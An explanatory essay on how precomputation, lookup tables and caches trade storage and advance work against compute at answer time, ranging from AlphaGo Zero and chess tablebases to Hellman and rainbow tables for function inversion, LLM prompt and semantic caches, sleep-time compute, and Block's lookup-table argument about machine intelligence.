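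According to Anthony and colleagues, progress in each round depends on how much search improves on the network and how much of that improvement the network can learn. If search adds 400 Elo and the network learns half of that gain, the network improves by 200 Elo. The cycle stalls if either figure falls close to zero.

AlphaGo Zero was probably limited by how much its network could learn. Ord says the program had plateaued by the end of the 40 days, after roughly 1,160 rounds. Search was still adding 2,130 points, so the network had plenty left to learn from it. A network of that size may have been unable to reproduce more of the search in one run.

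With language models, the cycle may stall earlier because extra reasoning doesn't always improve an answer, and a developer may have no reliable way to tell whether it has. Training on unchecked answers can pass one model's mistakes on to the next. Ord expects the approach to work best in mathematics and programming, where a developer can test solutions and train only on those that pass. For essays, Ord suggests writing many drafts, editing them heavily and keeping those that seem best, but judging the quality of an essay is much less certain.

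Ord also lists practical obstacles. Each round might need a larger model, or take so long that the developer can complete only a few. The cycle might also work only in some subjects, producing a model far above human level in mathematics but not in most other work.

### How inference compute becomes training compute

Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into search, as in the smaller board-game programs. If the games in the three-day run averaged 200 moves, search ran the network about 1.6 trillion times. The weight updates used about 1.4 billion positions. Even if updating on each position took three times as much compute as running the network once, search would account for more than 99% of the total.

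While the program plays against itself, it chooses moves with a fixed network, just as it would against a human opponent, but the results are then used to train the next network. The compute used in self-play therefore counts as training compute, and anyone who uses the finished model benefits from the earlier searches without repeating them.

The same accounting applies to a language model. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights works through a million problems and writes 50,000 tokens on each. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, this takes 10²² FLOP. If a model of the same size, distilled from this output, answers equally well in 500 tokens, it saves about 10¹⁶ FLOP per question. After about a million questions, the savings equal the compute used to generate its training data. A service with 100 million users who each ask one question a day would receive that many in about 15 minutes.

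Checking the examples increases the compute needed to collect them. If one attempt in ten passes, the developer needs 10²³ FLOP to collect a million good examples, and the distilled model must answer ten million questions to save that much. Still, 10²³ FLOP is less than 2% of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. A developer could therefore move a large amount of reasoning from inference into training while adding little to the training total, provided that the distilled model answers just as well.

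## Lookup tables and what precomputation costs

A distilled network only approximates its teacher's answers, and a developer has to test it to find out how much search it can replace. A lookup table stores exact answers, so the compute and storage it needs are easier to calculate. For one kind of problem, mathematicians have also proved a limit on how much work stored data can save.

### Chess endgames

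Chess programs look up endgames in tables called tablebases, which record the result of perfect play from each position. Programs build these tables by working backwards from checkmate, a method called retrograde analysis. They first mark as lost every position in which the side to move is in checkmate. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. The program applies these two rules repeatedly until they settle no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws.

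The program builds the smaller tables first because captures lead to positions with fewer pieces. It builds tables without pawns before tables with one pawn, and so on, because pawns can turn into other pieces. The program reuses each result for every position that leads to it, so it never has to search from a position to the end of the game.

In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the chess site Lichess, revoof reports that the tables for seven pieces, including the kings, cover about 424 trillion positions and took five months to generate. They take up 18.4 terabytes, or only 0.35 bits per position, because the results follow patterns that allow heavy compression.

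Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90, to 3.8 × 10¹⁶. Ronald de Man, who wrote the program that generates these tables, published an eight-piece version in 2026. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, written under the name syzygy, he estimates that the full set would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes. On a powerful home computer, each of the largest tables without pawns might take about 12 days to generate, and each of the largest with one pawn about a month. There are 2,520 tables in all, though many are far smaller. De Man sees storage as a bigger obstacle than computing time.

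A small part of the table can be very useful if it covers positions that players often reach. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables for eight-piece positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other on the same file. Neither pawn can reach the far side without a capture, and any capture leads to the seven-piece tables, so generating these tables doesn't require the other eight-piece tables. The blocked-pawn tables take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). They cover only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach.

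### Solving checkers with a table and a search

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many for a full table, but Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backwards from the end of the game to fill a table for every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start until each line of play reached the table.

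They also estimated what either method would have needed alone:

| Method | Data stored | Positions searched |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | about 10¹⁸ bytes, with excellent compression | none |
| Search only | none | about 10²¹, under very optimistic assumptions |
| Table and search | 237 gigabytes | about 10¹⁴ |

The table holds 39 trillion positions, or about one in 13 million of the game's positions. It saves so much search because the number of positions to examine grows exponentially with the length of the search. If a player has eight moves to consider each turn, the best possible tree search examines about 8ⁿᐟ² positions to look n turns ahead. A table that lets the search stop 20 turns earlier therefore makes it 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times smaller.

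The proof gives each side a strategy that never loses from the starting position, which game researchers call a weak solution. A full table would be a strong solution, which gives the result of every position. *Othello is Solved* (2023) also reports a weak solution, found by forward search.

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't have the many tens of terabytes needed to save every line of the proof, so they stored only the 10 million positions nearest the start. Each stored position represents a search of roughly 10 million more positions. When someone follows a line past the stored part, the program repeats the missing search, which takes about two minutes.

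Connect Four is small enough for a full table. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) produced an 89.6-gigabyte table in 47 hours on a single processor core. Players could manage without it, because an older table covered every position after eight turns and a program could solve any later position in seconds. Even with the full table, a program has to search for the fastest win, because the table records who wins but not how quickly. Finding the fastest win from the empty board took 9.2 seconds with the table and 128 seconds without it.

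Faster computers make larger tables possible, but only up to a point. The eight-piece tables for checkers took seven years to compute the first time, from 1989 to 1996, and one month in 2001. Chess as a whole has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions. Even at 0.35 bits per position, storing the lower number would take about 4 × 10³⁸ bytes, some 10²³ times de Man's estimate for eight pieces. Any table of answers grows this way, because each independent yes-or-no detail in a question doubles the number of entries.

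### Searching backwards through a function

Programs can exploit the rules of chess and checkers when they fill a table. Function inversion offers no such structure, and mathematicians can prove more about it. Let f be a function that maps each whole number from 1 to N to a number in the same range. Calculating f(x) from x takes one step. The problem is to find, for a given y, an x for which f(x) = y. One example is recovering a password from the scrambled form in which a computer stores it.

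Without preparation, the only general way to find x is to try one value after another, which takes up to N steps. A full table sorted by y reduces this to a single lookup but needs N entries. If N is 10¹², each entry takes about 5 bytes, so the table takes about 5 terabytes.

A method between these extremes is easiest to see when f is a permutation, meaning that no two inputs give the same output. *Quantum lower bound for inverting a permutation with advice* (Nayebi, Aaronson and colleagues, 2014) describes the simplest case, in which applying f repeatedly leads through all N numbers in a single cycle. Suppose N is 10¹², and the table stores every millionth number as a marker, together with the marker before it. To find the number just before y, one applies f until reaching a marker, jumps back to the previous marker, and applies f again until the next number would be y. This takes just under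 a million steps, and the table holds only a million markers.

If T is the number of steps after the question arrives and M is the number of stored words, each large enough for one number up to N, this method gives

T × M = N.

A table ten times larger makes each search ten times shorter.

### Hellman's chains

Most functions are not permutations. Several inputs can give the same output, so paths merge and there is no single circle to mark. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) introduced a way to use a partial table for these functions too.

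The preparation builds m chains, each made by starting from a different random number and applying f a fixed number of times, t. The table stores only the first and last numbers of each chain, sorted by the last number.

For a small example, let f multiply a number by itself, add 1 and keep the last two digits. Starting from 3, five applications give the chain

3 → 10 → 1 → 2 → 5 → 26.

The table stores only 3 and 26. To find which number f turns into 2, we first check whether 2 is a stored endpoint. It isn't, so we apply f to get 5, which isn't one either, and again to get 26, which is. The table lists 3 as the start of this chain, so we start from 3 and apply f until we reach 2. The number just before 2 is 1, so f(1) is 2.

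Some matches are false alarms. For example, to find which number gives 65, we apply f to 65, which also leads to 26. But the chain from 3 never passes through 65, because the two paths join only at 26. The correct answer, 8, isn't in this chain, so the search has to continue elsewhere. Hellman showed that false alarms increase the expected work by at most about half.

Storing m separate pairs of inputs and outputs would answer a fraction m/N of the N possible questions. If the table instead stores m chains of t numbers each, it covers up to m × t numbers, so the fraction rises to nearly m × t/N. Each search then takes about t steps.

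Chains can't cover everything, because they merge. Each of a new chain's t steps has a chance of about m × t/N of landing on a number the table already covers, so the expected number of collisions is about m × t²/N. Once this reaches 1, most new chains soon run into an old one and repeat it from there, so adding more chains gains little. At that point one table covers only about N/t numbers.

Hellman's solution was to build about t tables, each with a slightly different version of f, such as one that rearranges the digits of the output. Two chains in different tables may still meet, but they separate again at the next step. The tables hold M = m × t chains in total, and searching them takes about T = t × t steps. Since m × t² = N, these combine to give

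T × M² = N².

This formula ignores constant factors, such as the two words that each chain needs.

For N = 10¹², Hellman's method for a random function takes 10⁸ steps per search when it stores 10⁸ words, or half a gigabyte. One way to arrange this is 10,000 tables of 10,000 chains, each 10,000 steps long. With 10⁹ words, or 5 gigabytes, a search takes only 10⁶ steps. Ten times more storage therefore makes each search a hundred times shorter, compared with ten times shorter for a permutation. With only 10⁶ words, however, Hellman's method is no faster than trying every number, while the permutation method needs only 10⁶ steps.

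### What the table costs to build

Building Hellman's tables takes about N steps whatever their size, because the chains have to pass through most of the N numbers. His formula therefore trades storage against lookup time and leaves preparation fixed. Someone who does a tenth of the preparation can cover at most a tenth of the numbers.

Building the tables isn't worthwhile for a single question, because it takes N steps, while trying numbers one by one takes about N/2 on average. With N = 10¹² and T = 10⁸, the tables reduce the total work if there are three or more questions.

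Hellman also estimated the dollar cost of breaking a cipher with about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. A $4 million machine would spend a year on preparation and then solve 100 problems a day for five years. If there were enough problems to keep the machine busy, each solution would cost roughly $10, compared with about $5,000 for trying every key.

These savings depend on how one counts the cost of memory. Amirazizi and Hellman (1988), in *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs*, found that the usual methods have no lasting advantage over trying every possibility as problems grow. If answering each question ties up the whole memory, the cost is proportional to M × T. Under Hellman's formula this equals N²/M, which is at least N unless the table has more than N entries. Hellman's original machine reduced the cost by letting many processors share the same memory while they worked on different problems.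 Amirazizi and Hellman extended this idea with a design in which doubling the money spent on the machine would quadruple the number of solutions.

### How much better a table could be

In 1990 Andrew Yao proved that no method can do much better than T × M = N, even with unlimited time for preparation. Nayebi and colleagues recount a simpler puzzle that Yao also studied, which has the same limit. A player looks into 1,000 boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1, and may write down 10 bits of notes. Someone then names a box, and the player must say what is in it but may open only the other boxes.

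The best strategy is to divide the boxes into 10 groups of 100 and record whether each group contains an odd or even number of 1s. You can then work out what the named box contains by opening the other 99 boxes in its group. Yao proved that no strategy can guarantee success by opening fewer boxes.

Proofs of the limits on function inversion use a related idea. If a small table and a short search were enough to invert almost any function, they could be used to describe the function briefly. But a random function has no short description, so the table and the search can't both be small.

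The permutation method reaches Yao's limit. For random functions, a wide gap remains between the limit and Hellman's method. With N = 10¹² and constant factors left out, it looks like this:

| Words stored | Storage | Steps with Hellman's method | Steps at Yao's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 5 megabytes | 10¹² | 10⁶ |
| 10⁸ | 0.5 gigabytes | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| 10⁹ | 5 gigabytes | 10⁶ | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 50 gigabytes | 10⁴ | 100 |
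| 10¹² | 5 terabytes | 1 | 1 |

Nobody knows whether a better method exists in this gap or whether the true limit is higher than Yao's. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan showed in *The Function-Inversion Problem* (2019) that proving any higher limit for function inversion would also be progress on an open problem about circuits, which are networks of simple components that each combine a few values. That problem, open since the 1970s, is to find a specific function that small, shallow circuits provably cannot compute. Proving a higher limit therefore probably requires new mathematical ideas.

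Researchers have proved higher limits for some restricted methods. For example, *Lower Bounds on the Time/Memory Tradeoff of Function Inversion* (Chawin, Haitner and Mazor, 2021) considers tables whose contents are a linear function of f, such as sums of its values. With such a table, storage and search can't both be much smaller than N, so a table much smaller than N saves little searching. This result doesn't apply to Hellman's chains, because each step in a chain depends on the output of the one before.

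### Rainbow and prism tables

For decades, improvements to Hellman's method changed only the constant factors. The best known is the rainbow table, which Oechslin introduced in 2003 in *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*. It uses a different version of f for each step of the chain, whereas Hellman's method uses a different version for each table. Two chains that reach the same number then merge for good only if they reach it at the same step, so a single large table can replace many small ones.

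To search a rainbow table, a program has to guess the step at which y appears. For each guess, it applies the remaining versions of f in order and checks whether the result is a stored endpoint. A guess near the end of the chain takes few steps and one near the start takes almost t, so trying them all takes about t²/2 steps. This is half the work of Hellman's method, and nearly all of it is spent on wrong guesses.

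*Prism Tables* (Naor and Sieradzki, November 30, 2026) presents a way to reject wrong guesses sooner. The method adds Bloom filters at evenly spaced points along the chains, each a compact record of all the numbers the chains contain at that point. A filter always accepts a number that belongs there and rejects at least half of those that don't. A correct guess therefore passes every filter, while a wrong one usually fails at one of the first few.

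The number of filters is log N, the number of binary digits needed to write N, which is about 40 when N is 10¹². If chains are 10,000 steps long, there is a filter every 250 steps. A wrong guess lasts for about one and a half of these intervals, or 375 steps on average, compared with 5,000 in a rainbow table. Each filter needs only about two bits per chain, so all 40 together take up about as much space as the chains' first and last numbers. The new trade-off is

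T × M² = N² / log N,

again without constant factors. This is the first improvement on Hellman's formula that grows with N, except where the search takes only a handful of steps. For those very short searches, Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026), in *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime*, had reached Yao's limit two months earlier, with tables only a few times smaller than a full one.

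In practice the gain is smaller than log N because the filters use memory that could otherwise store chains. Naor and Sieradzki compared prism and rainbow tables of equal size on functions with N from about 1 million to 4 billion. The prism tables had room for only 58% as many chains, so each chain had to be 1.72 times as long to cover the same numbers. Since search time grows with the square of the chain length, this alone made the search take about three times as long.

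Prism tables still needed fewer steps at every size, and both kinds of table found the answer about 74% of the time. The advantage of prism tables rose from a factor of 1.92 for the smallest functions to 2.95 for the largest, where they cut the average search from about 804,000 steps to 273,000. If the trend continues, the advantage at N = 10¹² would be about 3.6, which is useful but small next to the factor of 10,000 between Hellman's method and Yao's limit when the table holds 10⁸ words.

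### Functions that are not random

Hellman's formula assumes that f behaves like a random function. Chains work badly if many inputs share an output. Suppose f turns half of all numbers into 7. About half the chains then arrive at 7 on any given step and merge. Amos Fiat and Moni Naor solved this problem in the 1990s by storing the most common outputs separately and making the chains skip them. In the worst case, their method gives

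T × M³ = N³.

With N = 10¹² and 10⁹ stored words, the search takes up to 10⁹ steps, compared with 10⁶ for a random function. Prism tables also improve this formula by a factor of log N.

Fiat and Naor's method works for every function, so it also helps with ordinary data. Suppose a program has a list of a million numbers and must find two that add up to a given total. It can store only the list and take about a million steps for each total, or store all trillion sums and look up the answer. *Data Structures Meet Cryptography* (Golovnev, Guo and colleagues, 2019) ​treated the sum of two numbers on the list as a function to invert, which gave the first useful methods between these extremes.

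In *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing*, Dinur and Golovnev (2025) then improved the result by using the fact that the function is a sum. With 10¹⁰ stored words, their formula gives about 10⁵ steps per question, while the general method takes 10⁶, which is no better than searching the list. Known structure can therefore make a table more effective, as it does in chess.

### Making preparation useless

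A designer can enlarge the function to prevent the use of tables. If N grows a thousandfold, a full table needs a thousand times more entries. Under Hellman's formula, keeping the table the same size makes the search a million times longer. Golovnev and colleagues point out that designing and testing a new function takes years and may introduce new weaknesses. They propose building a larger function from the old one by adding two of its outputs, so that each question involves a pair of inputs. The larger function's resistance to large tables depends on the unproven assumption that finding two numbers with a given sum remains hard even after extensive preparation.

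Salting is a simpler method. A system combines each input with a random value, called a salt, before applying the function. Each salt in effect creates a different function, so each salt needs its own table, as Naor and Sieradzki note.

Suppose there are 10¹² possible inputs and the salt is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. Precomputing every input with every salt value would take about 4.3 × 10²¹ steps. If the tables for each salt value took 5 gigabytes, the full set would fill about 21 million terabytes. Each additional bit of salt doubles both figures.

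The salt doesn't have to be secret, and password systems store it next to the scrambled password. Salting works because attackers can't build the table before they know the salt. Once they know it, trying all 10¹² inputs takes no longer than without one.

In the compute formula, a fresh salt for every case reduces n, the number of questions that can share one table, to 1. Building a table takes about N steps and answering one question directly takes at most N, so the table never saves computation. If a system reuses one salt for thousands of cases, those cases can share one table, which makes building it worthwhile.

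## Caches and work done between questions

A cache fills up during use, unlike a lookup table. Deployed language models use several kinds of cache. Some only save the model from processing the same text twice, while others let it reuse a conclusion.

### The key-value cache

A transformer uses all the text so far to choose each new token. In every layer, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values for each token. It compares the newest token with the earlier keys to set a weight for each earlier token, then combines the values in proportion to those weights. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point, so the model can store them in a key-value cache. It then computes new keys and values only for the latest token (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*).

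Suppose a model reads a 10,000-token prompt and writes a 1,000-token answer. Without a cache, it would reprocess the whole text for every token it writes, for a total of about 10.5 million tokens. With a cache, it processes each token once, or about 11,000 tokens.

The cache takes a lot of memory. Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, calculate its size for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The model has 80 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes each, so one token takes up

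2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

A Llama model with 70 billion weights needs a 41.9-gigabyte cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026). The text itself would fit in about half a megabyte. Keeping the cache saves a lot of compute, because processing one token again takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

Newer designs need far less memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the main part of this model's cache takes 890 bytes per token, partly because several layers share the same keys and values. At that size, 128,000 tokens take about 114 megabytes. DeepSeek can therefore keep the caches on disk for at least 72 hours.

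### Prompt caches

A prompt cache keeps the keys and values after the model has answered and reuses them for later requests that begin with the same text. That text may be a set of instructions, a contract or the conversation so far. The match must be exact from the first token, because every key and value depends on all the text before it. A developer who puts the current time at the top of each prompt therefore gets no benefit from the cache, but can avoid this by putting the time at the end.

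For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation lists these prices per million tokens of input:

| Use of the cache | Price |
|---|---|
| None | $8.00 |
| Write, kept for 5 minutes | $10.00 |
| Write, kept for 1 hour | $16.00 |
| Read | $0.20 |

Each read renews the five-minute lifetime at no extra charge. Twenty questions about a 100,000-token contract, each asked within five minutes of the last, would cost $16 without the cache and $1.38 with it, not counting the questions and answers. The five-minute cache saves money from the second request and the one-hour cache from the third. OpenAI offers lifetimes of 30 minutes and 12 hours, at 1.25 and 2.5 times its normal input price.

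Developers can also fill the cache before the first user arrives by sending the prompt and asking for an answer of zero tokens, so the model only processes the shared text.

According to Anthropic, caching does not change the response. Kfir and Kfir show that this holds mathematically if the text, the weights and the token positions are the same. In practice, computers may round slightly differently when they run the calculation another way. DeepSeek accepts a larger difference to save storage. It discards the part of the cache that covers only nearby text and, when necessary, rebuilds it approximately from the last 128 tokens, although an exact reconstruction would need thousands. The company reports almost no loss of quality.

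### Caches of whole answers

With a prompt cache, the model still has to work out every answer. A semantic cache can skip that work by reusing the answer to a similar earlier question. A small network turns each question into a list of numbers. The system measures how similar the new list is to earlier ones and returns a stored answer if the similarity passes a threshold.

Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, tested this method on 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 web searches:

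| Requests | Similarity threshold | Answered from the cache | Answered wrongly from the cache | Share of cached answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

A stricter threshold prevents many errors but gives up most of the savings. The true error rates are somewhat lower than these, because a human check found mistakes in the labels that mark answers as right or wrong.

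The questions "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" look very similar but need different answers. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that the system compares the new question with an old one, when it should check whether the old answer fits the new question. If a bad match scores higher than a good one, any threshold that lets in the good match also lets in the bad one.

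A verifier can check doubtful cache matches before the user sees them. Xin and Abouelseoud calculate that a perfect verifier would let the cache answer up to 21 percentage points more chatbot prompts and 28 points more searches, with no increase in errors. A small ready-made model used as the verifier gained at most 3 points on the chatbot prompts and did worse than a plain threshold on the searches. After training on examples from similar traffic, it gained up to 7 points on the prompts and 2 on the searches. Xin has a commercial product of this kind, though the study also reports failures.

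### Notes, plans and programs

A system can also reuse part of its reasoning from one question to answer another. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model find steps that recurred in its past solutions and save each one as a short named instruction. Giving the model relevant instructions with a new problem reduced its reasoning tokens by up to 46%, with equal or better accuracy.

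Other systems store plans or programs. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) saves an agent's past plans and adapts them to new tasks. *CPU-ARC* (2026) turns an expensive model's reasoning into program functions that a small, cheap model can run on similar problems with different details.

These stores carry reasoning from one question to another, unlike a prompt cache. Deleting a prompt cache makes the next answer slower and more expensive but doesn't change its content. An agent that loses its notes has to repeat the reasoning behind them and may reach a different conclusion.

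The two kinds of store often work together. Anthropic's recent models keep their earlier reasoning in a conversation by default, and later answers can build on its conclusions because they are still in the text. The prompt cache only reduces the compute needed to process that text again.

Agents don't always use the conclusions they have stored. In a small pilot experiment, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that an agent acted on the correct value in only 30 of the 55 cases where its memory system had retrieved it.

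### Reasoning before the question arrives

An agent can also work on a text before anyone asks about it. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sleep-time Compute*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, and Letta, which makes memory software for agents.

"Sleep-time Compute" divides a request into a context c, such as a document or a program's code, and a question q. Normally the model receives both together and reasons with a large budget B. In the paper's method, the model first receives only the context. It tries to predict what someone might ask, draws useful inferences and rewrites the context as a new text, c′. When the question arrives, the model answers from q and c′ with a much smaller budget b.

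The researchers made test problems by splitting existing ones into a context and a question, usually just before the final sentence. In one AIME problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of n, and whoever takes the last one wins. Alice goes first. From this context alone, a model could work out that Bob can force a win when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. The question then asks how many values of n up to 2024 let Bob win, so the model only has to count them to get the answer, 809.

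The tests used 60 AIME problems and 7,500 grade-school problems. With preparation, models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 18% on AIME and 13% on the school problems. Preparation also generally beat repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens after the question, even though the researchers counted a problem as solved by repeated sampling if any attempt was right.

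OpenAI's o1 gained little from preparation on AIME. On the school problems, models with the largest budgets did slightly better without it, perhaps because the rewritten context contained distracting material.

The fivefold saving doesn't count the compute used for preparation, which may exceed the saving if only one question follows. Lin and colleagues therefore generated extra questions about each school problem. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. This calculation treats a token generated while a user waits as ten times as expensive as one generated in advance, since fast responses use hardware less efficiently.

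Cost can therefore fall even when compute rises. Suppose preparation takes 20,000 tokens and shortens each of ten answers from 1,000 tokens to 200. The model then writes 22,000 tokens instead of 10,000. But because answer tokens are priced ten times higher than preparation tokens, the cost falls by a factor of 2.5, from 100,000 units to 40,000.

The gain from preparation grew steadily as questions became easier to predict from the context. The researchers measured predictability as the probability another language model assigned to each question given the context. In one of the most predictable examples, the context describes a field of grapes with a harvest every 12 months, and the question asks how many grapes the owner can harvest in two years. In one of the least predictable, the context describes a walk to a shop, and the question adds a 48-minute coffee stop. The predictable questions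 were also much simpler, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of predictability from that of simplicity.

The evidence from realistic work is weaker. On 33 changes to two open-source programs, preparation saved at most about a third of the tokens needed after the request, and with large budgets the agent did better without it. The researchers scored only whether the agent edited the right files, not whether its code worked.

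### Deciding what to prepare

Most of what a system could prepare in advance never gets used. Wang, Wang and Ma (2020), in *Predictive Precompute with Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a section of the Facebook app that users opened in only 11.1% of sessions. On the website, users needed one set of data in 7.1% of the daily busy periods. Preparing both for everyone would waste about nine-tenths of the work, so Facebook estimates how likely each user is to need the data and prepares it only if that probability is high enough.

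If a result costs c to prepare in advance and d to compute on demand, and the chance that someone will need it is p, preparation lowers the expected cost when

p > c / d.

Lin and colleagues assume that computing in advance costs a tenth as much as computing while the user waits. At that price, preparing anything with more than a 10% chance of use saves money on average. If both cost the same, preparing for a single uncertain question never saves money, but it can still shorten the wait. Preparing at night can cost less because computers needed for the daytime peak would otherwise stand idle.

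*Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (Thomas, 2026) applies this idea to a system that answers questions about a company's data. A nightly job of about 40 minutes updates important figures, breaks them down by categories such as region and product, and reruns the previous day's 50 most common questions. Thomas reports that the share of questions answered from stored results grew from about 20% in the first week to more than 90% after twelve weeks.

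Those percentages come from development and limited use, and Thomas acknowledges that they need testing with more varied users. In a separate benchmark of only two runs on one dataset, the system scored 225 points out of 300, against 194 for a standard agent, and used a thirteenth as many tokens. But the standard agent sent the whole conversation again on every turn, which explains much of the difference in tokens. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much the nightly preparation helped.

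Kfir and Kfir propose saving the key-value cache of every conversation with a personal assistant, so that the assistant can consult months of history without processing the text again. At 30,000 tokens a day, a year of text takes up about 49 megabytes, while the cache for Llama-3.3-70B would need 3.6 terabytes. Much of that storage would be wasted if nobody returned to most of the conversations. Kfir and Kfir have not yet measured whether saving the caches improves answers.

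Storing work is worthwhile only if the same work comes up again often enough to justify preparing and keeping the result. Doing work in advance also requires predicting what people will need. In either case, the result must still be correct when they need it.

### When stored results go out of date

A prompt cache avoids stale results by requiring an exact match. If someone edits a cached contract, the model has to process the text again from the first change onwards. A stored conclusion lacks this safeguard, because the answer can change even when the question doesn't.

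Conclusions that depend on many facts go out of date faster. If a fact has a 1% chance of changing each day, it has about a 7% chance of changing within a week. If a conclusion depends on ten such facts, and they change independently, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will change within a week.

An assistant that searches its memory for relevant entries can retrieve ones that are out of date. Suppose it has saved the best train for a user's journey to work, and the user then moves to another city. The assistant may still retrieve the old entry when asked about getting to work, because the entry is highly relevant to the question. *PACMI* (2026) addresses this by recording which memories depend on which others, so that when a fact changes, the system can mark everything that depends on it as doubtful. It keeps the old entries, since someone may later ask where the user used to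 live. Its test supplied the correct dependencies in advance, whereas a real assistant would have to work them out.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such changes in 400 scenarios about everyday topics. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question. They also struggled to recognize when a change in one part of a user's life invalidated related memories.

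A verifier can go out of date too. When Xin and Abouelseoud tested theirs on several years of customer-support messages, the share of correct matches shifted over time, and training on older examples made the verifier worse. Setting an expiry date on cached results limits stale answers, but a shorter lifetime means more repeated work because it discards more results that are still correct.

When a model is replaced, the new version can't use the saved keys and values because its weights are different, so it has to process every saved text again. Notes written in words still work, but their mistakes carry over along with their conclusions.

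## Whether a stored answer counts as deliberation

A program that looks up its answer in a table does almost no work after the question arrives. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a program thinks. Their arguments also help show where the deliberation behind a stored answer took place, and computer scientists have formalized parts of the problem.

### Block's machine

In a conversation test of the kind Alan Turing proposed, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), considers a stricter version that doesn't depend on how easily a judge is fooled. On this version, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By intelligence, Block means having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than someone else. Block then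 argues that even this is not enough:

1. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because a language has a finite number of words.
2. In principle, a large team could therefore list every conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. A simple machine could search the list for a conversation that begins with the remarks made so far, and type the next one.
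3. This machine could reply sensibly to anything a judge typed during the hour.
4. The machine has no intelligence of its own.

It follows that behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent. How the system produces its behaviour also matters.

Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. But according to Block, a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its own right, even though people built it.

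The table would be too large to build. If a judge may enter 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible inputs, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each. Storing a single reply to each remark would still leave about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if the judge types half the sentences. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument is about what intelligence is.

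*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this. If that is right, nobody needs to look inside the machine to tell this, and Block's conclusion doesn't follow.

### Where the table came from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky asks how such a giant lookup table (the "GLUT" of the title) could come to exist. Anyone can fill a multiplication table for numbers up to 100 by working out its 10,000 products. The obvious way to fill a table of human replies is to simulate a person's brain, run it through every possible conversation and record what it says. The table's replies then sound like a person's because the simulated person produced them earlier. Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, which can produce a speech about consciousness because someone at the other end is speaking.

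Yudkowsky writes about consciousness, but one can trace deliberation back in the same way. Block had already compared the machine with a two-way radio and noted that the person at the other end of a radio hears the question before answering it, while the programmers finish their work before the judge types anything. Both devices pass on someone else's deliberation, but the table's happens before the question arrives.

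Block also describes a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The player seems brilliant but only relays moves that the grandmasters work out during the games.

### Compactness and efficiency

A different reply is based on how much memory and time a system needs. Aaronson observes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that people judge one another to be conscious after a limited exchange, certainly less than 10²⁰ bits. A finite table could hold a reply for every such exchange, so a program that passes a conversation test exists in principle. Anyone who claims that no computer could pass must therefore argue that it would need too much time or memory.

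*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) answers that the lookup table merely shows how enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum. The table's size therefore matters. Doubling the longest conversation from 100 tokens to 200 raises the number of possible inputs from 10⁴⁷⁰ to 10⁹⁴⁰, while a program that compares every token with every other would need only about four times as many comparisons.

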